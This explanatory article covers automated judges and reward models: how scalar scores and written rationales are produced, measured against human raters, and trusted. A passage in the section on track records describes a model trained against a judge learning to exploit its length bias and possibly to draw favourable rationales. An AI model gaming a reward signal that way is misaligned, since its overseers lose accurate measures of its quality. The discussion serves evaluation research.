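# Numerical scores and written rationales in automated judging

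## How automated judges produce scores and reasons

An automated judge is a model that grades or compares text, code or other output in place of a human rater. Most are large language models. Some return only a scalar score, a single number that serves as the verdict. Others also write a rationale, which is text giving reasons for the verdict.

On 27 June 2025, the chip company NVIDIA released two judges, one that returns only a number and one that also writes reasons. The documentation for each includes a worked example. For the number-only judge, NVIDIA (2025) used the question "What is 1+1?" The answer "1+1=2" received 2.27 and "1+1=3" received −5.81. For the judge that writes reasons, NVIDIA (2025) used the sum 1+2, with the answers "1+2=4" and "1+2=3". This judge first wrote a short paragraph on each answer. It described the first as mathematically incorrect and "mostly unhelpful except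 for being on-topic", and the second as accurate, clear and relevant, adding that the second lacked extra detail but that simplicity suited the question. It then scored the answers 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave a ranking score of 6, which means that the second answer is much better.

Both judges ranked the right answer first. The second judge's paragraph mentions the missing detail, which may explain why correct arithmetic earned only 4 out of 5. Whether that detail lowered the score is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated rationale matches what actually produced the verdict.

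### Scalar reward models

A reward model is a judge that developers train on human preferences and then use to train another model or to select among its outputs. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers build one from an existing language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Normally the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual conversion, in which developers add a small layer called the value head. This layer takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and sums the results. The sum is the score, and the model generates no text to produce it.

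The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction), with the answer people preferred marked. NVIDIA trained its number-only judge on 30,799 such prompts. When people rank more than two answers, developers split the ranking into pairs, so nine answers yield 36 pairs. Most developers use only which answer people preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. Lambert notes that Meta used preference strength to train its Llama 2 reward model but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

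Training then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It turns two scores, $r_i$ and $r_j$, into the probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2.1 and 0.9. The difference is 1.2, $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and 1/1.30 is about 0.77, so the model predicts that people would choose the first answer about 77 times in 100. The training penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. Here it is 0.26 if they chose the first answer and 1.46 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all pairs.

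Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.1 and 10.9, which still differ by 1.2, so the probability is still 0.77 and the penalty is unchanged. Nothing in the training fixes a zero point, so a score of 2.1 has no meaning alone, because it could belong to the best or the worst answer in a batch. The shift can also differ between prompts, because every training pair compares two answers to the same prompt. NVIDIA therefore warns users that a higher score means a better answer only when the prompt is the same. In the opening example, only the gap of 8.08 between the two scores is informative, so −5.81 does not measure how wrong "1+1=3" is. The formula converts that gap to a probability above 0.999, though this is approximate because NVIDIA trained with a scaled variant of Bradley–Terry.

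Some scalar models avoid part of this problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learn from absolute ratings, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the predicted and human ratings. Adding a constant to accurate predictions raises that penalty, so the ratings anchor the scale, though it is less clear how firmly. NVIDIA's 2024 model *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward* combined Bradley–Terry with rating-based training and still came with the warning against comparing scores across prompts.

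A judge can also produce a bare number without a value head. In October 2025, NVIDIA released a judge that is given an answer and a principle, such as "correctness", and asked whether the answer satisfies the principle, yes or no (NVIDIA, 2025). The score is the model's internal score for "Yes" minus its internal score for "No". The correct answer to 1+1 scored 4.875 and the wrong one scored −4.875. The same correct answer scored 2.27 on the other NVIDIA judge, but the difference between 2.27 and 4.875 is meaningless.

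### Prompted judges and judges trained to write

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives grading instructions in ordinary language, without special training in grading. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early and influential benchmark (a standard test) for chat models. The judge must compare two answers on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their length and order, and give a short explanation before naming a winner or a tie. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes the prompt for Arena-Hard, a later benchmark. That prompt tells the judge to write its own answer to the user's question first, then compare both candidates with it and correct their mistakes.

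A prompted language model acting as a judge does not always give its users reasons, because the prompt can rule them out. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a prompt that lists four criteria and then asks for "only a single integer score from 0 to 100, with no explanation".

*RightDiff* (2026) sorts current judges into prompted models, scalar reward models, and generative reward models. Generative reward models are a hybrid of the other two, and developers train them to write out a judgment before giving a preference. Ye, Li and colleagues trained one such model, Con-J, from preference data in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024). Con-J returns a record with a "rationale" field, which holds a step-by-step explanation and check of the answers, followed by a "better_answer" field, which holds a 1 or a 2. This order, called reason-first judging, lets the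 verdict depend on the reasons.

One question in Ye and colleagues' paper asks for the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. The first answer sets out the formula and gets 6. The second is shorter and states that 96 / 16 = 5. A good rationale would point out the division error. A scalar model could also rank the pair correctly, but a reader could not tell from its two scores whether the error or the brevity had lowered the second one.

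A rationale that lists faults is also called a critique. Some judges also produce other text besides the rationale. NVIDIA's generative judge generates a reasoning trace before its analysis, which is the rationale. The sample code in its documentation discards the trace and prints only the analysis and the scores.

### One answer at a time, or two

Judges can grade each answer separately (pointwise grading) or compare two answers and pick the better one (pairwise grading). A scalar reward model usually scores answers one by one, and the scores are then subtracted to compare them. Generative judges can work either way. NVIDIA's generative judge gave "1+2=4" a 2 both when grading it alone and when grading it beside the correct answer, though the stated reasons differed slightly. The answer got credit for attempting the question in the expected format when graded alone, and for being on topic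 when graded in the pair.

Pointwise grading requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as *SCAN* (2025) points out. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. But pairwise verdicts are usually more reliable, according to earlier studies that *SCAN* cites. *UniCreative* (2026), which deals with creative writing, suggests that this is because a mark such as 8/10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and a second answer gives the judge something to compare against.

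*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) provides evidence in favor of absolute scoring. It tested answers containing distractors, features that appeal to a judge without improving the answer. The distractors flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores. This result may be compatible with the evidence for pairwise grading, which could be better at distinguishing between ordinary answers but easier to fool when the system that writes the answers has learned what the judge favors. The choice may hardly matter for scalar models. Ye and colleagues trained both versions, and the accuracies differed by only 0.2 percentage points in each of three domains.

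### Measuring agreement with people

Agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of human raters. The simplest measure is accuracy on preference pairs, which *Beyond Correctness* (2025) defines for scalar models as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy uses only the order of the two scores, which suits Bradley–Terry models. It can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), for instance, leaves out ties and counts only unambiguous preferences, which excludes the pairs people found closest.

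When raters give each item its own mark, researchers often use rank correlation, which asks whether the judge and the humans put the items in the same order. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each item and computes

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ items. If a judge orders five essays as a teacher does except for swapping two neighbours, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

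Correlation does not detect a judge that is uniformly too harsh. Subtracting a point from every mark leaves their order unchanged. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative case in which a judge scores 0.3 points too low throughout. Its Pearson correlation with human raters, which is calculated from the marks themselves rather than their order, is 0.95, but its Cohen's kappa is only 0.45.

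Kappa measures how often two raters give the same verdict, after a correction for the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person each pass 80 of 100 items, and they both pass the same 70 and both fail the same 10, they disagree on the other 20, so raw agreement is 80%. Two raters who passed 80% of items at random would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, which makes $P_e$ 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which is only "fair" on the customary scale. A judge that passed every item would also agree with this person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

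Han and colleagues applied both tests to 54 language models, which scored answers from systems that look up documents before replying. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus. Only 27 of these also agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (average kappa 0.801). The raters' own agreement is a more useful standard than a perfect kappa of 1. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that the field has no settled threshold at which a judge may replace people. They propose a direct test, using 50 to 100 examples and at least three human annotators, to check whether the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

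All these figures depend on whose verdicts serve as the standard. Crowd workers do small rating tasks for pay, often without special knowledge of the subject. They might prefer a fluent medical answer with a wrong dosage that a doctor would catch. A judge that makes the same mistake would agree with the crowd but not the doctor, so high agreement with one group is weak evidence of agreement with the other. Calderon and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models outperformed crowd workers, and other work in which they struggled with tasks that need domain expertise. "Expert" can also mean different things. Han and colleagues used it for professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, relevant knowledge and experience of similar rating work, who had to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot.

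Some test sets take their correct verdicts from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rather than from people. NVIDIA's 2024 reward model trailed a rival on hard chat questions. NVIDIA found that the gap was at most 2.2 percentage points where people had supplied the verdicts and between 10.8 and 19.2 points where GPT-4 had.

### Where judges are in use

Researchers use judges to score benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and to label data in medicine, psychology and social science, and developers use them in training. According to *RewardBench 2*, reward models are used throughout post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Liu and colleagues add that reward models also filter training data and pick the best of several answers when a model is in use. Developers also train with judges that write text. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), for example, supplied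 the feedback for training the company's Nemotron 3 Super model.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies judges that mark students' mathematics solutions against a rubric and a reference answer, where a missing step can affect how much partial credit a student gets. Han and colleagues set the task nearest to what companies do when they monitor a question-answering product. It included 346 samples based on corporate documents such as earnings transcripts and regulatory filings.

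## The argument against a bare score, and the reply that a track record is enough

A teacher who uses a judge to mark mathematics, or a company that uses one to monitor a product, has to decide when to accept its verdicts. Critics of scalar scores hold that a number alone gives them too little to go on. Their argument has three premises:

1. A verdict deserves trust only as far as its grounds can be checked.
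2. A single number does not show its grounds.
3. Written reasons do show them.

If all three are true, a judge that writes reasons can earn trust that a judge returning only a number cannot. Premise 3 combines four claims:

- Judges agree better with human experts when they reason before they score.
- The reasons a judge gives match the reasons experts give.
- The written reasons are what produced the score.
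- Readers can use the reasons to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Any of these four claims could be true while the others are false. A judge might mark essays more accurately after writing a paragraph of reasons for each one, even if no teacher would have given those reasons. Its reasons might also exactly match a teacher's even though the essay's length determined the mark. Premises 1 and 2 do not depend on any of the four claims.

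### What a single number leaves out

Developers of generative judges often use premise 2 to explain why they built them. Ye and colleagues introduced Con-J with the complaint that scalar models "lack interpretability". *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls scalar methods "direct and often effective" but objects that they offer "no intermediate reasoning steps to justify the model's decisions". *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of 0.6543 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could measure helpfulness, correctness, coherence or "some opaque combination of all three". All three groups were presenting an alternative to scalar models, so they had an interest in making this complaint. Chen and colleagues also describe the reasoning of earlier generative judges as often superficial.

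Suppose two answers about the risks of ibuprofen each score 6 out of 10. One covers the main risks but cites a study that does not exist. The other cites real studies but leaves out stomach bleeding. The first needs a new citation and the second needs a warning, but the score does not show which correction an answer needs. Users also cannot tell from the score whether they disagree with the judge. A medical publisher might reject any answer with an invented citation and consider 6 far too high, while a patient might worry more about the missing warning, but neither can tell whether the judge detected the fault they care about.

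A judge's result on a whole test set can be ambiguous in the same way. Imagine 100 pairs of answers in which the more accurate answer is always the longer one, and people preferred it in 90 pairs. A judge that responds only to accuracy and a judge that responds only to length will make the same choices, so both will agree with people in 90% of pairs. Now imagine 100 new pairs in which the more accurate answer is longer in half and shorter in the other half. If people still prefer the more accurate answer 90% of the time in each half, the accuracy judge still agrees with them in 90% of pairs. The length judge agrees with them in 45 of the 50 pairs where the more accurate answer is longer but only 5 of the other 50, so its agreement falls to 50%, no better than guessing. Ye and colleagues regard this as a real risk for scalar models, because a model trained on data in which people mostly preferred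 longer answers is likely to favor long answers.

The new pairs revealed the judge's preference for longer answers without any written rationales, so the example is partly an argument for better test sets. But someone had to suspect that preference before building the set. Rationales might have raised the suspicion by repeatedly praising answers for their detail. They might also have hidden the problem by describing the longer answers as more accurate.

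### Getting more information from a scoring model

Developers can get more out of a judge than one number without asking it to write. The simplest way is to have it score each criterion separately. The two ibuprofen answers might then receive these marks:

| Answer | Sourcing | Completeness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Missing warning | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

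The averages are still equal, but the marks now show roughly what is wrong with each answer, though not which citation is false or which risk is missing. Each mark is also a bare number with the original problem on a smaller scale, since a "sourcing" score might depend on how many references an answer has rather than whether they exist. Faults that fit no criterion do not appear.

Anugraha and colleagues raise a further objection to ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a set of qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Its developers fixed the set during training, so a user who wants to add a criterion has to retrain the model. This is a limit of ArmoRM's design more than of separate scores in general. NVIDIA's yes-or-no judge, for example, accepts a new principle with each use.

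A judge can also return a distribution of scores. A language model that is about to write a mark from 1 to 10 assigns a probability to every possible mark, and developers can read these probabilities. The average is 6 if all the probability is on 6, and also if half is on 2 and half on 10, but a user might accept the 6 in the first case and ask a person to check the answer in the second. The spread does not show what the uncertainty is about, or when the model is confident and wrong, as the length judge would be whenever one answer was much longer than the other.

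Other methods explain a scalar model from outside. One is to edit the answer and score it again. If deleting the invented citation raises the answer's score from 6 to 8, then the citation, or something that went with it, was lowering the score. Deleting it also shortens the answer, so a careful tester would try replacing it with a real citation of the same length. Attribution methods divide the score among the answer's words according to how much each contributed. A third approach is to fit a simple formula that predicts the scores of many answers from features such as length and number of references. This would quickly expose the length judge.

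One advantage of these methods over a written rationale is that they measure what changes the score without relying on the judge's own description. But an edit only tests a feature that someone thought to edit, and testing features one at a time can mislead. Suppose a judge deducts four points if an answer contains any factual error, and an answer with two errors scores 6. Correcting either error alone leaves the score at 6, so a tester might conclude that neither matters, although correcting both would raise it to 10. Even a complete account of which features affect the score would not show that they should affect it.

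Premise 2 is therefore true for someone who receives only the number, such as a student given a mark. It is less true for a developer who has the model and can run it thousands of times. Some systems avoid the choice between a score and a rationale by computing the score from a list of errors.

### The case for a track record

Premise 1 would rule out much of the trust people place in instruments. Few people can explain how a digital thermometer works, and its reading comes with no reasons. People trust it because thermometers of that kind have given correct readings many times. Similarly, a doctor can rely on a blood test without knowing its chemistry if they know how often it detects the disease and how often it gives a false alarm.

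Doctors have also relied on treatments with good track records that they couldn't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a mood stabilizer, is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed the theory to be false. A patient who asked her surgeon for reasons before those trials would have heard a convincing rationale for needless surgery. Aristotle similarly observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone.

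Preferring a judge that explains its verdicts can also mean accepting more errors. Suppose a scalar judge gets 95% of verdicts right and a judge that writes reasons gets 90% right. Over 1,000 answers, the scalar judge makes 50 errors and the other makes 100. Readers of the written reasons would have to catch at least 50 of those 100 errors, without overturning any correct verdicts, to match the scalar judge's accuracy. If the judge that writes reasons is at least as accurate as the scalar judge, the only remaining drawback is the extra computation needed to produce the text.

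A track record supports only the kind of decision that someone has tested. In a well-known medical case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using it to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Defenders of track records can reply that the hospital should have tested the model for that decision, but critics can answer that a readable list of the factors behind the model's predictions would have revealed the danger before anyone thought of the test. Using a scalar reward model's score as a pass mark across different prompts would be a similar mistake.

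Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, turn the appeal to a track record into a philosophical theory. They write about computer simulations, in which a program may take far more steps than a person could check. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup makes it likely that the next one will be good only if it came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one.

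Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to give grounds for calling it reliable, and they describe four kinds:

- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program correctly solves its equations, then compare its results with measurements.
- Robustness: researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though they differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would affect.
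- History: techniques carry a record of earlier successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge: specialists choose the assumptions and know what range of results to expect. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly. Most of it fits automated judges well. Developers can validate a judge against human verdicts, compare it with judges trained on other data, and keep a history of its failures. Verification is harder to transfer. Scientists can check a simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve, but developers have no equation for a good answer to check a judge's learned weights against.

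*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán and Formanek, argues that people who rely on a computational system must also assess its trustworthiness rather than assume that it is correct. To assess an automated judge, users need human verdicts on cases like their own, but many have only the accuracy that the developer published.

### When the record stops being a guide

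Under computational reliabilism, a method that is reliable in one situation is taken to be reliable in similar ones, but it can be hard to tell which situations are similar enough. For example, suppose a blood test detects 95% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, 95% of positive results are correct. If a health service uses the same test on 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 are ill, it will get 95 correct positives and 495 false ones. Only 16% of positive results are then correct, although the test has not changed. An automated judge that flags faulty answers would show a similar drop in the share of its flags that are correct if a developer moved it from a poor model's answers to those of a model that rarely makes mistakes.

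Changes in the text itself can also affect a judge. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took chat questions with a preferred and a rejected answer and altered them in ten ways. Five alterations changed the question, for example by adding typing errors or a meaningless web link at the end. The other five changed the answers, for example by using synonyms, adding length or translating them into another language. For each pair, the paper compared the probability that a judge gave to the preferred answer before and after the change, then tested whether the average drop was larger than chance would explain.

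Only four of 26 reward models showed no significant drop in confidence under any alteration. Translation lowered the confidence of the other 22, and the meaningless link lowered the confidence of 13. A drop in confidence is less serious than a wrong verdict, since the judge may still choose the right answer. Some drops may be reasonable, because a synonym can slightly change what an answer means. But the link has no bearing on which answer is better, and measuring accuracy on a clean test set would not have revealed its effect. The models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

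None of the four steady models was generative, and the three large language models that Zang and colleagues tested as generative judges all had significant drops. This is weak evidence about rationales, because generative judges can return a score without writing reasons.

Zang and colleagues then selected ten of the reward models, five fragile and five robust. They trained two chat models with each reward model, one under normal conditions and one with altered questions and answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each pair. The more fragile the reward model was, the worse the chat model trained under altered conditions did against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Ten models is a small sample, and picking them from the two ends of the range tends to strengthen a correlation. Still, the result supports both sides of the argument. It shows that test-set accuracy is an incomplete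 record, but also that testers can find the weakness and anticipate its consequences without reading rationales.

A track record is less reliable when developers train a model to raise the score. If the length judge supplies the training signal, the model will learn to write longer answers, whether or not they are accurate. Length will then stop indicating accuracy, even though it did in the test set. The judge's 90% record came from answers that nobody had optimized for its score. The same problem can occur with a thermometer, though it rarely does. If a child who wants to stay home from school holds one against a lamp, the parent can't rely on its record with honest patients.

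Developers can respond by retesting the judge on the new model's answers against fresh human verdicts, and repeating this as training continues. That keeps the record relevant, but it is expensive, and the record always describes an earlier version of the model. Written reasons could help if they changed visibly when the judge began to reward the wrong thing. But they could fail in the same way as the score if the model learned to write answers that drew favorable reasons.

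Even when nothing changes, a record is also limited because it describes a group of verdicts. Knowing that a judge is right 90% of the time does not identify the wrong 10%. The scores give some help, because a small gap between two answers indicates a close decision. The average also gives every error the same weight. If a face-recognition system identified thousands of suspects correctly and then helped to convict an innocent person, its accuracy would barely change. A judge that approves one dangerous medical answer in 10,000 has an excellent record, but that error rate may still be unacceptable.

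Premise 1 is too strong, since a good record on similar cases is also a reason for trust. A weaker version still holds, which is that visible grounds are needed more as cases differ more from those tested and as a single error does more harm. The need also depends on how closely people supervise the system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Judges used in training are close to autonomous, because they may score huge numbers of answers that no person sees. Written reasons do not automatically fix this, since nobody reads them either unless the developer samples them.

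### What a stated reason commits a judge to

A different argument for giving reasons comes from law and does not rest on accuracy. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, points out that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that she has a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, though other considerations may outweigh it. Someone who gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children should expect a friend to ask for a donation to another charity that does the same.

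When a court gives a reason, it commits itself to deciding like cases alike. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred people from property because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when courts enforce it. The Court did not apply this reasoning to every will, contract or trespass case it seemed to cover. Critics could point out the inconsistency because the Court had put its reason in writing.

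Schauer accepts that some decisions don't need reasons. A trial judge who had to explain every "sustained" or "overruled" would bring the trial to a halt. Juries give no reasons, partly because twelve people may agree on a verdict for different reasons and partly because the system is designed to keep outsiders from examining how they decided. Giving reasons also limits a court's freedom in later cases that it cannot foresee. So the legal system accepts many bare verdicts, even though it takes reasons very seriously.

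The same logic makes an automated judge's rationale useful. If a judge writes that an answer lost four points for an invented citation, other answers with invented citations should lose points too. A user can collect twenty such answers and check whether they do. A developer could run the same test on a scalar model, but couldn't tell from a bare 6 that citations were what to test.

A court is held to its stated reasons because lawyers quote them in later cases. An automated judge usually cannot see what it wrote about earlier answers, so it can penalize an invented citation in one answer and overlook one in the next. Schauer notes that judicial opinions often justify decisions reached on other grounds, yet those opinions still constrain later cases. A model's rationale does not constrain its later verdicts in this way unless someone compares them.

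## How writing reasons first can change the score

A judge's rationale can change the score it gives an answer if the judge writes the rationale first, because of the way language models produce text. The rationale does not bind the judge's verdict on the next answer.

### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

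$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of each token depends only on earlier tokens, so a rationale can raise or lower the probability of each possible score only if it comes before the score.

Let $x$ stand for the grading instructions and the answer to be judged, $r$ for a rationale and $s$ for a verdict. The overall probability that a reason-first judge reaches verdict $s$ is

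$$P(s \mid x)=\sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, r)$$

When a judge writes its rationale first, the overall probability of a verdict is the average of its probabilities after each possible rationale, weighted by how likely the judge is to write that rationale. Suppose a judge marks the answer "96 / 16 = 5". In 70% of attempts it points out the division error, and it then writes "incorrect" with probability 0.98. In the other 30% it praises the answer's brevity, and it then writes "incorrect" with probability 0.20. The overall probability of "incorrect" is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 0.75. But each attempt contains only one rationale, so a user sees either a judge that is almost certain the answer is wrong or one that is fairly confident it is right.

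Nobody can list every possible rationale, so developers estimate the sum from a sample. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to check mathematics solutions step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each was correct. They generated 32 rationales per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes". In one problem, a man cancels a $60 cable package, pays $10 for Netflix and buys two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, so it put his saving at $42 instead of $34. A judge trained to output only a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The step-by-step judge calculated the correct price of $16, and its average probability of "Yes" was 0.0015.

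On a harder algebra problem, the score-only judge gave a wrong solution 0.827, while the step-by-step judge gave it an average of 0.438 across several rationales. In the rationale printed in the paper, the judge found the mistake and answered "No", but it probably missed the mistake in some of the others, since the average is well above zero. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate how the mechanism works, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

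A score-only judge must get from the answer to the verdict without writing anything down. A judge that writes can record an intermediate result, such as the $16, and use it in later steps. If that result is wrong, the error can carry into those steps too. Under the formula, the score also need not depend on the rationale, since $P(s \mid x, r)$ could be the same for every $r$. Some prompts are meant to prevent this by making the judge settle on its evidence before it scores.

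### When the score comes first

A score-first judge gives its score before its reasons. The prompt in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), for example, tells the judge to "first give the total score" and then explain it in up to 100 words. If the judge notices a mistake while explaining a 5, it can admit the mistake or explain it away, but it has already written the score. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) point out that if the model were cut off right after the rating, a score-first judge would produce the same output as a score-only judge.

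In their own experiments, Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate summaries and dialogue replies. Its ratings generally correlated better with human ratings when the prompt asked for an explanation after the score than when it asked for the score alone. The explanations cannot have caused this, because the model wrote them after the scores. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model instructed to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to those people give. The request for reasons is part of $x$, so it can affect the score even when the reasons come after it.

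The instruction "scores ONLY" may itself have made the ratings worse, which would be a simpler explanation. In another of their results, a prompt that asked how good the text was, without restricting the form of the reply, also did better than the score-only prompt on almost every criterion, although ChatGPT mostly replied with a single number. Comparing a reason-first prompt with a score-only prompt therefore mixes the effect of the reasons with that of the instructions. Comparing reason-first with score-first judging is a fairer test of the reasons, because both prompts ask for them.

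The order of the score and rationale in the visible reply can also be misleading. If a judge writes a hidden reasoning trace first, a score at the start of the reply may depend on several pages of reasoning.

### What judges write before the score

Judges can write several kinds of text before a score. Suppose a German doctor's notice reads "Die Praxis bleibt am Montag geschlossen. Termine vergeben wir nur telefonisch." It means that the surgery is closed on Monday and makes appointments by phone only. A system translates it as "The surgery remains open on Monday. We assign appointments only telephonically." These invented specimens show how judges using four formats might assess it:

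| Format | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Free explanation | "The translation gets the opening day wrong, which would mislead patients. Rating: 2" |
| Self-written steps | "1. Read the source and find its main points. 2. Check whether the translation conveys them. 3. Assign a score from 1 to 5." Then, for this translation: "2" |
| Notes on each criterion | "Accuracy: 'open' should be 'closed'. 1. Fluency: clear but stiff. 4." |
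| Error list | "'open': major, mistranslation. 'assign': minor, terminology. 'telephonically': minor, style." |

In a free explanation, the judge decides what to discuss, so it can raise a fault that no one anticipated, but nothing determines how much each fault should lower the score. In the first specimen, the judge does not mention the stiff wording, so a reader cannot tell whether that wording lowered the rating.

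*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for judging summaries and dialogue in which the model writes its own evaluation steps. The developer describes the task, defines one criterion, such as coherence, and adds the line "Evaluation Steps:", after which the model writes the list. For coherence, it wrote three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The developer then pastes these steps into the prompt for every summary. Each prompt ends with a form marked "scores ONLY".

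Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, the usual name for reasoning that a model writes out before an answer, but the model writes these steps before it sees any of the summaries. They therefore belong to $x$ in the formula, not to $r$, and they affect every score without identifying a fault in any particular text. G-Eval still outputs only a number. Chiang and Lee add that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria. *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by having the model first explain what the task means and how it relates to its existing knowledge, which again explains the task rather than a verdict.

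Notes on each criterion give a reader more to check. In *Which is better?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) had models score summaries separately for relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency, then averaged the four marks. They suspected that asking for a single overall mark leaves it unclear how to combine the criteria. If a judge covers all four criteria in one reply, a harsh note on the first can lower the marks for the rest, because the later marks depend on the earlier text. A developer can avoid this by using a separate prompt for each criterion.

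### Scores computed from errors

A score can be computed entirely from a list of errors. The usual scheme for this is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which European research projects developed for human reviewers of translations. The reviewer marks each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity. A fixed formula then adds up the penalties to produce the score.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that many later systems adopted. A minor error costs 1 point and a major error costs 5. A minor punctuation error costs only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse costs 25. Reviewers mark at most five errors per segment, so penalties run from 0 to 25. The translated notice has two minor errors and one major error:

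$$1 + 1 + 5 = 7$$

This is the strongest form of a logical account, because the score follows from the listed errors and their weights. The penalty falls to 6 if an editor shows that "telephonically" is acceptable, and to 2 if the editor shows that "open" is correct. With a free-form explanation, a reader who deletes a sentence can't calculate what the new rating should be, and the judge might have given the same rating without that sentence.

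The calculation is only as good as the list and the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. With the weight of 10 that the MQM standard recommends, the notice would have a penalty of 12. Labeling an error "major" is also a judgment, which adds four points at a weight of 5, and the list doesn't have to include a reason for it. Reviewers often disagree about such judgments. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of professional MQM reviewers of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, though this was still better than with methods that ask only for a score.

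The arithmetic also does not explain how the model produced its list of errors. The model writes the list token by token, so a poor first impression of the translation could lead it to mark more errors. The scheme counts only faults, so a dull but correct translation and an elegant one both get a penalty of 0. The scheme may therefore suit safety notices better than poems.

### Error lists written by models

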